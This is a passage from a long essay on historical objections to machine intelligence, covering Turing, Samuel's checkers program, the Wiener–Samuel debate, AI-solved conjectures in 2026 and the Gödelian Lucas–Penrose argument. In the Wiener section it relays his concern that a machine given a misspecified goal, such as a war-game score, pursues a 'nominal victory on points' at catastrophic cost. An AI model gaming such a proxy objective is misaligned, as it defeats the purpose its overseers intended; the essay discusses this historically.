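1. Give the machine a reward signal, which makes whatever it has just done more likely to happen again, and a punishment signal, which makes it less likely.
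2. Add a channel for instructions in some symbolic language, because rewards and punishments alone carry very little information.
3. See how well the machine learns, change the program and try again. The experimenter does the work that natural selection does in evolution, but faster, because he can look for the cause of a weakness.

Turing saw that a machine changing its own rules could sound paradoxical, since fixed rules determine everything it does. He answered that the rules that change are less fundamental, and that the fixed rules determine how they change. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because Congress can pass and repeal laws while the Constitution stays the same.

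Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would "often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". The objection assumes that people know everything their orders will lead to, and they cannot know this if they don't know what is going on inside the machine. But in 1950 this was still mostly a plan. Turing had taught one child machine a few things, but he said the method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

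### The builders reassure the public

Most of Turing's colleagues preferred Hartree's view, at least in public. Jones found repeated assurances in the BBC's talks that computers do not think. In June 1950 the physicist Donald MacKay explained binary numbers and computer storage to listeners, apparently to show how mechanical computers were, and said that a computer's "opinions are not its own". Jones points out that a similar account of the brain's basic processes might not have proved anything about people either. In a series the following spring, Hartree said that the machine carries out its instructions "literally and blindly and without thinking". The Manchester mathematician Max Newman made a similar point in his talk, and Turing disagreed in his own a week later.

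American builders did the same. Paul Armer ran the computing department at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. In *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines* (1960), he recalled that he and others who built and ran computers had been quick to say that their machines did not think. He named rivalry as a major reason for his own former view. His account is unusually direct testimony that something other than evidence influenced these denials, as Turing had suspected.

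Armer also discussed the "obedient slave" argument, that a computer merely carries out its orders and so cannot be intelligent. The comparison is strange, because slaves are people and can think while they obey. Turing had used the same image in 1947. He said that people built computers to treat them as slaves, giving them only jobs thought out in detail, and asked whether people always had to use the machines that way.

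One critic in Armer's account wanted a machine to prove Fermat's last theorem before he would take its intelligence seriously. No human being had managed this, and none did until Andrew Wiles in 1994, so the critic's standard would have excluded every mathematician then alive. (Raising the standard as machines improve became something of a habit.)

However, Hong (2004) notes in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* that the promoters of the Perceptron, an early neural network from 1958, advertised it as the first machine capable of original ideas.

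### How a program learned to beat its author

By then Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had a much better test of Lovelace's remark. He had been writing programs to play checkers (draughts). Just before he demonstrated the first one, the head of IBM predicted that the demonstration would raise the company's share price by fifteen points, and it did.

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel explained how the program chose a move. It couldn't follow every line of play to the end, since that might involve 10^40 choices, so it did this:

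1. It listed its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own next moves and so on, usually to a depth of at least three moves. It went deeper when a capture was coming.
2. It gave each position at the end of these lines a score, by adding up measures such as the advantage in pieces, each multiplied by a weight for its importance.
3. It worked backwards from those scores, assuming that it would always pick the move with the highest score and the opponent the move with the lowest.
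4. It played the move that came out best.

The program learned in two ways. One was rote learning, in which it saved positions that came up in play, along with the scores it had worked out for them by looking ahead. If it looked three moves ahead in a later game and reached a saved position, that position's score already took account of three further moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. It could then save the new score and reach nine moves the next time.

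The other way was to adjust the weights. One copy of the program, Alpha, changed its weights while playing another copy, Beta, whose weights stayed fixed. Suppose a position scored 2 at first sight but 5 after Alpha looked ahead. Alpha had undervalued it, so Alpha gave more weight to the features that counted in the position's favour. If Alpha won, Beta took over its weights. Alpha also dropped features that proved useless and tried others from a list Samuel had drawn up.

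After eight or ten hours of playing time, the program could play better than Samuel. He had deliberately not given it standard openings or other expert knowledge, so it is hard to see how he could have programmed its good moves when he could not find them himself at the board. Playing better than Samuel was enough to challenge the objection, even though the program was no champion and, according to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, never lived up to its publicity.

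Samuel did give the program its aim. He told it that having more pieces than the opponent was good. If he had reversed the sign, he wrote, the program would have tried to lose its pieces and could "only learn to play a better and better give-away game".

### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, May 1960), he attacked the belief that only what has been put into a machine can come out of it. He thought people drew a dangerous conclusion from this belief, that a machine made by humans would always remain under human control.

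His evidence was the checkers program. He wrote that such machines could defeat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of play, and that people who had played against them found their tactics and strategy original. He concluded that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers".

Wiener's argument about danger depends on the machine's speed and the choice of its aim. He allowed that people might in principle come to understand anything a machine does, but they might do so long after it had finished, when it was too late to step in. He compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall over because they receive no signals about where their limbs are. The owner of an automatic bottle factory set to produce as much as possible may be bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier.

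His most serious example was nuclear war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the game's scoring did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing national survival. He wrote that people who use a machine they cannot easily stop had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want, and not "a colorful imitation of it".

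He also used the image of the slave against the objection. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that many clever Greek slaves in Rome had really directed their masters.

Samuel answered in September, defending the objection against Wiener even though he had written the checkers program himself. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer specified. In Samuel's view, anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people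 act as mechanically as machines.

The dilemma would not have troubled Turing, who thought it quite possible that people are machines of a kind. It only works on readers who have already ruled this out. The phrase "put in" also has two meanings. If Samuel put in everything that follows from his rules and the games the program played, then nothing else came out, but in that sense nature and upbringing put in everything a person does. If he put in only what he knew, then his own program is a counterexample to the claim that nothing else came out.

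Wiener and Samuel disagreed less about purposes than they seemed to. Wiener also wrote that people put the purpose into the machine, but he feared they would put in the wrong one. The give-away game is a small example, since the program can become very good at losing without any will of its own. So even if Samuel was right that machines only carry out human instructions, that doesn't make them safe, because people give bad instructions.

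Samuel returned to the subject about twenty years later, in comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that events had shown his fears to be largely unjustified. Samuel argued from the record of computers up to then and did not repeat his earlier claim that nothing comes out which has not been put in. He also faulted the younger Wiener for treating difficult tasks as impossible for computers. But two decades without a disaster are little evidence against Wiener's main worry, which was what would happen as machines became more capable.

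Good evidence against the objection had arrived by 1959, but the man who produced it was still defending the objection a year later. So the objection did not depend on ignorance of what the machines could do.

### Tests that bear her name

Later researchers tried to turn Lovelace's remark into something that a machine could pass or fail. Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, thought that a program could get through Turing's test by trickery and wanted one that required it to originate something. A machine passes theirs if it meets these conditions:

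- It produces some output, such as a story.
- The output is no fluke of the hardware, and the machine can repeat the process that led to it.
- The designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the machine produced it.

The last condition is the odd one, because nobody thinks a poet would stop being original if a brain scientist explained how the poem came about. The condition also makes the result depend on how well people understand the machine. The designers of a neural network can explain how they trained it, but usually not why it produced a particular sentence. It is unclear which kind of explanation should count.

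Mark Riedl's *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014) dropped this condition. In his version, a human judge asks for a certain kind of work, such as a story, and sets requirements for it in ordinary language. The machine passes if the judge is satisfied, and a referee makes sure that the request is realistic for an average person. This test is more practical but much further from Lovelace's objection, because a machine that writes a story on request is still doing what it was told to do.

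The most famous example of machine originality came from Go, another board game. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played the Korean champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to expert commentators, but it turned out to be strong. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would have chosen it about one time in ten thousand. The program had learned first from human games and then, like Samuel's program, by playing against itself. The move easily meets Turing's 1951 standard, since it was interesting and nobody had anticipated it. Samuel could still have pointed out that people had given AlphaGo the goal of winning.

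### Parrots and open problems

The objection came back with language models, neural networks that learn to predict text. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and colleagues (2021) described such a model as stitching together sequences of words from its training text according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. They were mainly concerned with meaning and the harm that large models might do, but many people took up the phrase "stochastic parrot" for the simpler idea that a language model can only rearrange what people have already written.

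The comparison with a parrot is older than computers. In a 1949 lecture, Jefferson cited Descartes on the parrot, which repeats only what people have taught it. Gonçalves credits Darren Abramson with finding the evidence that Turing read and annotated the passage. Turing thought that questioning would expose a parrot, just as an examiner asks a follow-up question when he suspects that a student has learned an answer by heart.

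Open problems in mathematics are a harder examination, because there is no known answer to learn by heart. In 2026 AI systems began to solve famous ones:

- In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had put forward in 1946. It concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and Erdős had expected this number to grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The Decoder (2026), in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.
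- By July the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture gave a simple condition under which one could always undo a transformation built from polynomials by means of another such transformation. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that it is extremely quick to check but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.
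- In November mathematicians had a proof, found with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 that governs how the prime numbers are distributed.

There were other cases like these. In early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post by djbinder (2026) on the forum LessWrong, reported that 32 of the hundred open problems mentioned most in mathematicians' papers had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade, so the count does not support the suspicion that machines are mainly good at finding counterexamples.

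Lovelace's most specific claim, about mathematics, was that the engine could not anticipate "analytical relations or truths". That was reasonable to write about the Analytical Engine, but it is false of the machines of 2026. The idea that a model is a parrot also fails, since nobody had written down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to repeat. Some of the new proofs surely combine methods that people invented, but so do most proofs by people, and Turing's question about the seed planted by teaching applies to both.

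The claim about orders still holds and always will. Erdős and Bernhard Riemann posed these questions, and people chose to have machines work on them. Someone could now argue that real originality lies in asking the question. This claim is narrower than the one Hartree and Samuel defended, and solving old conjectures can't refute it.

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a protest, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating its famous problems as a benchmark. They wrote that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

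The medallists accepted that AI can now solve major problems. Their complaint was about what mathematics is for, and it would stand even if the machines were more original than any mathematician, so it is not the old objection with "it does not understand" in place of "it does not originate". A proof that settles a question but teaches people little is a disappointment whoever finds it. Lovelace had hoped that preparing formulae for the engine would lead mathematicians to investigate them more deeply. In her scheme they had to do that work before the engine could start, whereas a company can now have a conjecture settled before anyone outside has studied the argument.

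## Gödel's theorem: a limit on machines but not on minds?

The AI systems that settled famous conjectures in 2026 are subject to a limit that logicians proved in the 1930s. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. Five years later Turing proved a similar result about machines. Some people have concluded that a human mind can do something no machine can, because a person can see that a statement is true even when the machine cannot prove it. This is the mathematical objection on Turing's list.

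### A question that defeats any machine

Turing stated the limit in terms of his imitation game. An interrogator describes some machine in full and asks, "Will this machine ever answer 'Yes' to any question?" Call the machine that has to reply the Predictor, and suppose that it always gives the same reply to the same question. However good it is, someone can design another machine, the Spoiler, that defeats it. The Spoiler works like this:

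1. It ignores whatever question anyone puts to it.
2. It runs a copy of the Predictor on the question of whether the Spoiler will ever answer "Yes".
3. It does the opposite of what the copy predicts. If the copy gives no reply, the Spoiler goes on waiting.

The Spoiler needs a description of itself for this, and it can get one without circularity. Its program can contain a description with a gap in it and an instruction to fill the gap with a copy of that same incomplete text.

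| Predictor's reply about the Spoiler | What the Spoiler does | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | Answers "No" to everything | "No" |
| "No" | Answers "Yes" to everything | "Yes" |
| None, however long one waits | Answers nothing | "No" |

Both definite replies are wrong, and giving no reply is also a failure. More storage or speed doesn't help, because Turing's result holds even for a machine with unlimited storage and time. A better Predictor might handle the old Spoiler easily, but a new Spoiler would defeat it.

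The objection comes from the bottom row. If you know that the Predictor never makes a false statement, you know that it will give no answer about the Spoiler. The Spoiler will therefore never answer "Yes", so you can work out that the correct reply is "No", which the Predictor can never give.

### The same trick in a formal system

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems mechanically, so a machine can search through all its proofs one by one. Ordinary arithmetic is enough for reasoning about what machines do, because each step of a machine can be coded as a number. Suppose the Predictor searches for proofs in such a system. It replies "No" if it finds a proof that the Spoiler never answers "Yes", and "Yes" if it finds a proof that the Spoiler answers "Yes".

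Suppose the system is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. If the Predictor found a proof that the Spoiler never answers "Yes", the Spoiler would answer "Yes" after a finite calculation. That calculation could be checked line by line within the system, so the system would also prove that the Spoiler does answer "Yes", which is a contradiction. A proof that the Spoiler does answer "Yes" would lead to a contradiction in much the same way. So there is no proof either way, the Predictor searches for ever, and the Spoiler never answers anything.

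The statement "The Spoiler never answers 'Yes'" is therefore true, although the system cannot prove it. This makes it a Gödel sentence, a statement that a given consistent formal system cannot prove, although it is true if the system is consistent. (Gödel's own example amounts to "This formula is unprovable in the system".)

The reasoning above is simple enough to carry out inside the system, so the system can prove that *if* it is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove the Gödel sentence, which is impossible. So no consistent system of this kind can prove the formula that expresses its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and most of the later argument depends on it.

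### Post, Gödel, Lucas and Penrose

The American logician Emil Post found much of this in 1921, ten years before Gödel, but did not publish it at the time. Copeland (2008), in *The Mathematical Objection*, quotes the account Post wrote in 1941. Post argued that once someone has made a machine, "we could prove a theorem it does not prove". He concluded that logic is "essentially creative" and that a mathematician is more than a clever being who does quickly what a machine could do eventually. But he thought this showed only that people cannot build a machine that does all the thinking they can, not that people are not machines.

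Gödel made a stronger claim in 1939. According to Sieg (2020), in *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, he told a logic class that a machine would never replace the human mind, even for deciding whether a formula is a tautology. In his Gibbs Lecture of 1951 he argued more carefully, for an either-or:

- either the human mind, even within pure mathematics, infinitely surpasses any finite machine,
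- or there are problems about whole numbers that the human mind can never solve.

If some sound machine can prove everything the mind can, then the mind cannot prove that machine's Gödel sentence, because the machine cannot. Gödel did not rule out that both halves of his disjunction are true.

Gödel believed that the mind surpasses machines because he shared the German mathematician David Hilbert's conviction that people can in principle answer every well-posed mathematical question. Copeland points out that this conviction is an extra premise, and that without it the theorem does not settle the matter. Gödel agreed, and in 1972 he wrote to the logician Hao Wang that a theorem-proving machine equivalent to mathematical intuition might exist. He added that people might even discover such a machine by experience, but could not prove that it was equivalent.

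The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas dropped the "or". Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued in four steps:

1. Any machine is a concrete version of a formal system.
2. So if it is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which it cannot produce as true.
3. We can see that this sentence is true.
4. So no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Lucas wrote that almost every mathematical logician he had asked admitted to similar thoughts but was reluctant to commit to them before seeing the whole argument set out. In a later retrospect on the paper, he explained why he had used Gödel's theorem even though Turing's is easier to prove and applies directly to machines. He thought that Gödel's theorem shows that the unprovable formula is also true, and that truth has an obvious bearing on the nature of mind.

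The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose brought the argument to a much wider public in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and added a conclusion about physics. Hodges (2000) sets out the reasoning in *Uncomputability in the work of Alan Turing and Roger Penrose*. Penrose agreed with Gödel that the mind can do what no machine can, but he insisted that the mind has a physical basis, so he concluded that something in the brain's physics must be impossible to compute. He looked for it in quantum mechanics, in the still unknown laws by which a spread-out quantum state reduces to a single outcome. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he worded his conclusion about mathematicians more cautiously, writing that they do not discover truths by using a "knowably sound algorithm", a procedure they could know never gives a false result.

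Two founders of the theory of computation, Post and Gödel, partly supported this objection. Lucas and Penrose, who stated it most boldly, came from outside the field.

### Turing: from intuition to mistakes

Turing took the same problem seriously well before he replied to it. In his 1938 doctoral thesis, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, he divided mathematical reasoning into intuition and ingenuity. Intuition makes "spontaneous judgments" that do not come from conscious reasoning. Ingenuity arranges the propositions so that nobody can seriously doubt the intuitive steps that remain. Before Gödel, some had hoped to replace all intuitive judgments with a finite number of rules. Gödel's theorem showed that this was impossible, and Turing wanted to know how little intuition one could get by with.

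Turing started from a logical system and extended it to one that proves more, for instance by adding its Gödel sentence as a new axiom. The stronger system has a new Gödel sentence, so he kept repeating the step. Then he combined all the resulting systems into one and continued from there. A machine can carry out the derivations in any of these systems. But to use the whole scheme, someone has to recognise which formulas correctly label a stage in the series, and Turing left this to intuition. He was willing to assume unlimited ingenuity because a machine can search through every proof, so that "ingenuity is replaced by patience".

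In the same thesis, Turing imagined an "oracle" that supplies answers no machine can calculate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he said nothing about its nature except that it could not be a machine. He did not use the word "brain" in his writing of this period.

By 1947 Turing could answer the objection without mentioning intuition. In his *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*, given to the London Mathematical Society, he first set out the objection that a machine built to separate the provable formulas of certain systems from the unprovable ones must sometimes give no answer, while a mathematician would look for new methods of proof and ought eventually to reach a decision. He asked for "fair play" for the machine, which could be allowed to give an occasional wrong answer instead of none. Mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new techniques, and people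 forgive them and give them another chance. "If a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent," Turing said, but he added that the theorems do not limit the intelligence of a machine that is not claimed to be infallible.

His report *Intelligent Machinery*, written the next year, gives an example. The mathematician Gauss, as a small boy, had to add 15 + 18 + 21 and so on up to 54. He immediately wrote down 483, presumably because he had seen that the numbers rise by equal steps and used a formula. Turing imagined giving the class another sum, which begins 23 + 34 + 45 and seems to rise by elevens, but has 112 where the pattern would give 111. The same quickness to see a pattern might lead Gauss to use the formula again and get the sum wrong, while duller children, adding one number at a time, would get it right.

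If the Predictor can make mistakes, you lose your advantage as an onlooker in the case of the Spoiler. You could work out the correct reply in advance only because you knew the Predictor never errs. If it sometimes errs, it may reply "No", and then the Spoiler will answer "Yes". You can still wait for the Predictor's reply and contradict it. Turing (1950) admitted that this gives people a genuine feeling of superiority, but he didn't think they should make much of it, because they are often wrong themselves.

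Turing also argued in 1950 that nobody had offered any sort of proof that the human intellect is free of such limits. He added that a person scores only a "petty triumph" over one machine at a time and cannot triumph over all machines at once, since there may always be a cleverer one. This second point is weaker than it looks, because Lucas does not need to beat all machines at once. If he really could find, for each machine, one truth that he knows and it cannot prove, he would differ from every machine, which is all he claims.

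Copeland finds a better argument in the remark about cleverer machines. On his reading, Turing thought that a mind is equivalent to some machine at each stage, but becomes equivalent to a different one when it learns a new method of proof, so the old Gödel sentence is no longer a problem. Gödel had considered a similar idea, about a race of ever better theorem-proving machines. But he saw that if the plan by which the machines develop is itself mechanical, one machine could do the work of the whole race, and that machine has a Gödel sentence too. Copeland suggests that Turing might have answered this by appealing to chance, because Turing wanted a random element in machines that learn.

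### When did he change his mind?

Hodges, Turing's biographer, thinks Turing changed his mind in about 1941. In his 1983 biography, Hodges had dated the change to 1936, when Turing finished his paper on computable numbers, but he later decided that Turing's 1938 thesis did not fit this date. During the war, Turing led the work on German naval codes at Bletchley Park, where he saw machines, and people working like machines, do better than human guesswork and judgment. He began to discuss intelligent machines with his colleagues and to talk about the brain. Hodges infers that Turing now thought even apparent flashes of intuition were computable.

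Copeland disagrees, saying there is "no textual evidence whatever" for such a reversal. Turing still wrote about intuition in letters of about 1940 to Max Newman, who had introduced him to mathematical logic at Cambridge. In these letters, intuition chooses which proof-checking machine to use, and the rest is mechanical. Peter Hilton, a close friend of Turing's who worked with him at Bletchley, told Copeland that if Turing's thinking was changing so dramatically, "he concealed the fact very effectively".

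Turing certainly changed his vocabulary and emphasis, but it is much less clear that he gave up a belief, because the thesis does not commit him to the view that no machine is capable of intuition. It does not explain what the brain does in a moment of intuition. In 1938 he also described intuitive judgments as "often but by no means invariably correct", so he had already made half of his 1947 reply.

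Turing did not become entirely confident afterwards either. In a lecture of about 1951, which Copeland quotes, he said that for any theorem-proving machine there will be cases where it gives no answer "but a mathematician would be able to". Hodges notes that Turing pressed the point about mistakes less firmly in 1951 than in 1950. In his last paper, in 1954, Turing concluded rather vaguely that people must interpret formal systems with common sense. Hodges suspects that Turing was never completely sure he had dealt with the problem.

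### Does anyone know that the system is consistent?

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam had published the most important reply in 1960, a year before Lucas's paper. Putnam argued that a person can prove only that a given machine's Gödel sentence is true if the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the person has to know that the machine is consistent, and he is unlikely to know this if the machine is complicated enough to be a serious model of a mind.

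This is a real difficulty, since expert logicians have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a few logical axioms that seemed evident to him, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him showing that they led to a contradiction.

Lucas replied that an inconsistent machine is a bad model of the mind. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so such a machine would prove even that 2 + 2 = 5, whereas people do not believe everything. He thought that when people contradict themselves, they are like a machine that has malfunctioned, and that they correct the fault when they notice it.

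This argument works against a machine that mechanically draws every consequence of everything it accepts. But Turing had asked for a machine that guesses, finds out it was wrong and tries something else. Such a machine can hold inconsistent beliefs for years without concluding that 2 + 2 = 5, just as Frege did. The fact that people don't assert everything doesn't show that all their beliefs are consistent, because they may just not have drawn the awkward conclusions yet.

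The journal that published Lucas's paper also printed a reply by C. H. Whiteley, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962). Whiteley did not want to defend mechanism, but he objected to having the issue settled by what looked like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". He applied the same trick to Lucas, using a sentence to the effect that Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence. Everyone else can see that it is true and say so without contradiction. Lucas can't, but nobody would conclude that the rest of us have a higher kind of mind. The example is informal, and it is debatable whether such a sentence states anything, but it illustrates that when others can assert a sentence and one person can't, the difference may reflect only whom the sentence is about.

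In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967), Paul Benacerraf was suspicious of how people drew philosophical implications from the theorem, and examined what Lucas's reasoning establishes. He concluded that a mind might be a machine that cannot identify its own program. To write down a machine's Gödel sentence you need its program, just as you need the Predictor's design to build the Spoiler. If I am a machine but don't know which, I can't construct the sentence that would defeat me. Even if someone handed me the right program, I might have no way of knowing that it was mine, or that it was consistent. This is close to what Post had said about building a machine, and to what Gödel told Wang in 1972.

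Lucas replied that his argument was a challenge. Anyone who claims that the mind is a machine should say which machine, and Lucas will then produce its Gödel sentence. That seems fair as a rule of debate, but it proves less than he wanted. He can win against a machine that someone has specified and that he knows to be consistent, but someone who claims that the mind is a machine without being able to specify which one may still be right.

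### Penrose tries again

Penrose knew these replies. Some critics have written as if he had overlooked human error, but Hodges notes that he argued against that reply at length. Penrose thought that individual mistakes do not matter, because mathematicians can recognise and correct them. What matters is what they could in principle establish beyond doubt. In *Shadows of the Mind* he also gave a new argument, which does not require anyone to inspect a program and check that it is sound:

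1. Suppose that everything I can establish beyond doubt in mathematics is exactly what some formal system F proves.
2. I know that what I establish beyond doubt is true. So, if I am F, F proves only truths.
3. The system made by adding the statement "I am F" to F then also proves only truths. So its Gödel sentence is true, and it cannot prove that sentence.
4. But I have just worked out, from the assumption that I am F, that this sentence is true. A system that contains F and that assumption should be able to do the same.
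5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

This version is much harder to answer than Lucas's, because the soundness of F follows from the supposition and needs no separate evidence. In a 1995 reply, the philosopher David Chalmers objected to the second step, arguing that the claim to know one's own soundness leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not one is a machine. If he is right, the contradiction in the last step is no reason to reject the supposition that I am F. Penrose replied in 1996 that he needed to claim soundness only for simple statements, such as that a particular calculation never ends.

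The logician Solomon Feferman also wrote a reply in 1995. He found technical mistakes in Penrose's account of the logic, though he did not think they decided the matter. He agreed with Penrose's conclusion and thought a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he said Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen this view.

Peter Koellner, a philosopher and logician at Harvard, wrote out axioms for idealised human knowledge and for truth to check which of these arguments succeed. In papers published in 2016 and 2018, he found that Gödel's either-or follows from such axioms, but that neither half follows alone. Penrose's new argument also fails in a natural system for the notions it needs. A defender can reject the axioms, but Gödel's cautious claim of 1951 has held up better than the bolder ones built on it.

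Copeland draws attention to a different problem, which Penrose himself pointed out. The argument works just as well against a machine with an oracle that can tell whether any ordinary machine will ever stop. There are also questions this machine can't answer, so by Penrose's reasoning the mind is not that machine either. The same is true of a machine with a stronger oracle. Penrose called this conclusion "rather alarming" and suggested that the mind may not be equivalent to any machine of this kind, with or without an oracle, and might be "just different". So besides ruling out computers, his argument seems to rule out almost any definite account of what the mind can do, including the physical account he was hoping for.

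### Accurate, trusted and human-level

The argument has reappeared in work on current AI systems. The most careful example is by two computer scientists, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*. They define three properties:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may reply "don't know".
- A group of people trust it if they assume that it is accurate.
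- It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can have all three. Their proof uses the Spoiler again. They write a program that queries the system about whether the program itself always stops. If the system answers yes, the program runs forever; otherwise it stops at once. An accurate system therefore cannot answer yes, so the program stops. People who trust the system can prove this in a few lines, but the system must leave the question unanswered. Training it to handle this program doesn't help, because a new program defeats the retrained system.

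Two extensions bring the result closer to real computers. The first adds a time limit. For any limit *T*, there is a program that does not stop within *T* steps, but the system has to reply "don't know" unless it runs for nearly *T* steps itself. People who trust the system have a short proof that the program does not stop within the limit, and the proof stays equally short however large *T* is. The second extension lets the system answer with probabilities, as long as each is within 0.25 of the true one. If the system itself always stops, there is a program that stops with a probability of at least 99 per cent, but about which the system never gives an answer.

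None of this shows that people are cleverer than machines, and Panigrahy and Sharan say they did not aim to show it. The human proof assumes that the system is accurate, and it fails if that assumption is wrong. A second AI system that trusted the first could give the same proof, so the division is between a reasoner and anyone, human or machine, who trusts it. The theorem also does not apply to a system that sometimes states falsehoods, as language models do. No one has proved that such a system cannot reason at human level, a point Turing made in 1947.

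Panigrahy and Sharan mention related results, including one from 2024 that hallucinations (confident false statements) are unavoidable in a certain formal model of language models. Such results guarantee that each system fails somewhere, but they don't establish how often it fails or whether anyone would ever ask the question it fails on.

Other writers use Gödel more loosely. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, argues that neural networks of the current kind can never become generally intelligent at any size, and cites the Gödelian argument among many others. Bui presents this as a conceptual case, does not derive it from the theorem, and argues against the Gödelian argument in an appendix. The conclusion would be hard to derive from the theorem anyway, because incompleteness applies to every kind of program and so can't show that neural networks are worse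 than some other design.

### A system that vouches for its own proofs

In *Provability of Consistency* (November 2026), the logician Sergei Artemov attacked the argument from the opposite direction, rejecting the common view that a formal system cannot prove its own consistency. His main example is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. By Gödel's second theorem, these axioms do not prove the single formula "For every number *x*, *x* does not encode a proof that 0 = 1". Artemov gives a procedure that takes any number and writes out a proof, within arithmetic, that the number does not encode a proof that 0 = 1. He then proves, also within arithmetic, that the procedure always works.

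The procedure measures how complicated the formulas in a supposed proof of 0 = 1 are. It constructs a definition of truth that works up to that level of complexity, then checks that the axioms used are true and that the rules lead only from truths to truths. Since 0 = 1 is false, it can't be the last line. No single definition of truth within arithmetic covers every arithmetical formula, so the procedure needs new definitions as the proofs become more complicated. This is why one can't combine its results into a proof of Gödel's formula.

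Artemov argues that Hilbert meant consistency in this sense, as a claim about actual, finite proofs, and that Gödel's formula is stronger. He concludes that his findings "dismantle the Lucas-Penrose argument". This goes too far, because he accepts Gödel's theorem, and arithmetic still does not prove its own Gödel sentence. A Predictor that reasons in Peano arithmetic gives no answer about its Spoiler, while a person who trusts arithmetic can give the right one. Artemov's result does answer the claim that a machine can have no internal assurance at all that its proofs are sound.

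The assurance it provides is also open to question. Artemov describes a rival procedure that passes the same formal test with a trick. If a number does encode a proof that 0 = 1, the procedure uses the contradiction to "prove" that there is no such proof. To exclude such cases, he requires a genuine informal argument behind the formal one. He correctly points out that Gödel's approach also needs a judgment about which formula really expresses consistency. But Lucas could object that a human has to make these judgments.

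### Persuaded, or never affected?

The replies to the objection came early enough to have persuaded the pioneers. Turing had answered it by 1947, before there was a field of AI, and Putnam answered Lucas's version before Lucas published it. The founders of AI also knew about the theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Minsky's 1967 textbook with helping to spread Turing's account of computation, which implies the limit. Minsky called Turing's replies satisfactory that same year, so he knew the mathematics and had an argument for setting the objection aside.

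This is harder to believe of most people in the field. Philosophers and logicians debated Lucas's argument for decades. *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, records numerous objections, and the critics do not all fault the same step. Hodges observed in 2000 that virtually the whole scientific world accepted Turing's assumption that the mind is mechanical, and that Penrose's views were widely considered absurd, though not by Hodges. Many researchers probably rejected the conclusion as absurd without looking for the faulty step.

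They could do so because, even if Lucas had been right, the objection gave a programmer in 1961 no reason to give up any project then under way. It predicts failure on questions constructed from the machine's own program, which nobody needed a computer to answer. It set no limit on how well a program could play chess, translate Russian or prove theorems that people cared about. The argument also depends on the machine being infallible, and the programs made plenty of mistakes.

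## The brain is not digital

Turing's universal computer can copy any machine that moves in separate steps, but nerves do not seem to work in steps. The seventh objection on his list, the argument from continuity in the nervous system, starts from this fact. It probably came from Jefferson, and it goes like this:

1. The signals in a nervous system vary smoothly in size.
2. A digital computer has to round each signal to one of a finite number of values, so its copy of a brain contains small errors.
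3. A small error in the signal that reaches a nerve cell can make a large difference to the signal that leaves it.
4. The copy will therefore soon behave differently from the brain, so no digital computer can mimic one.

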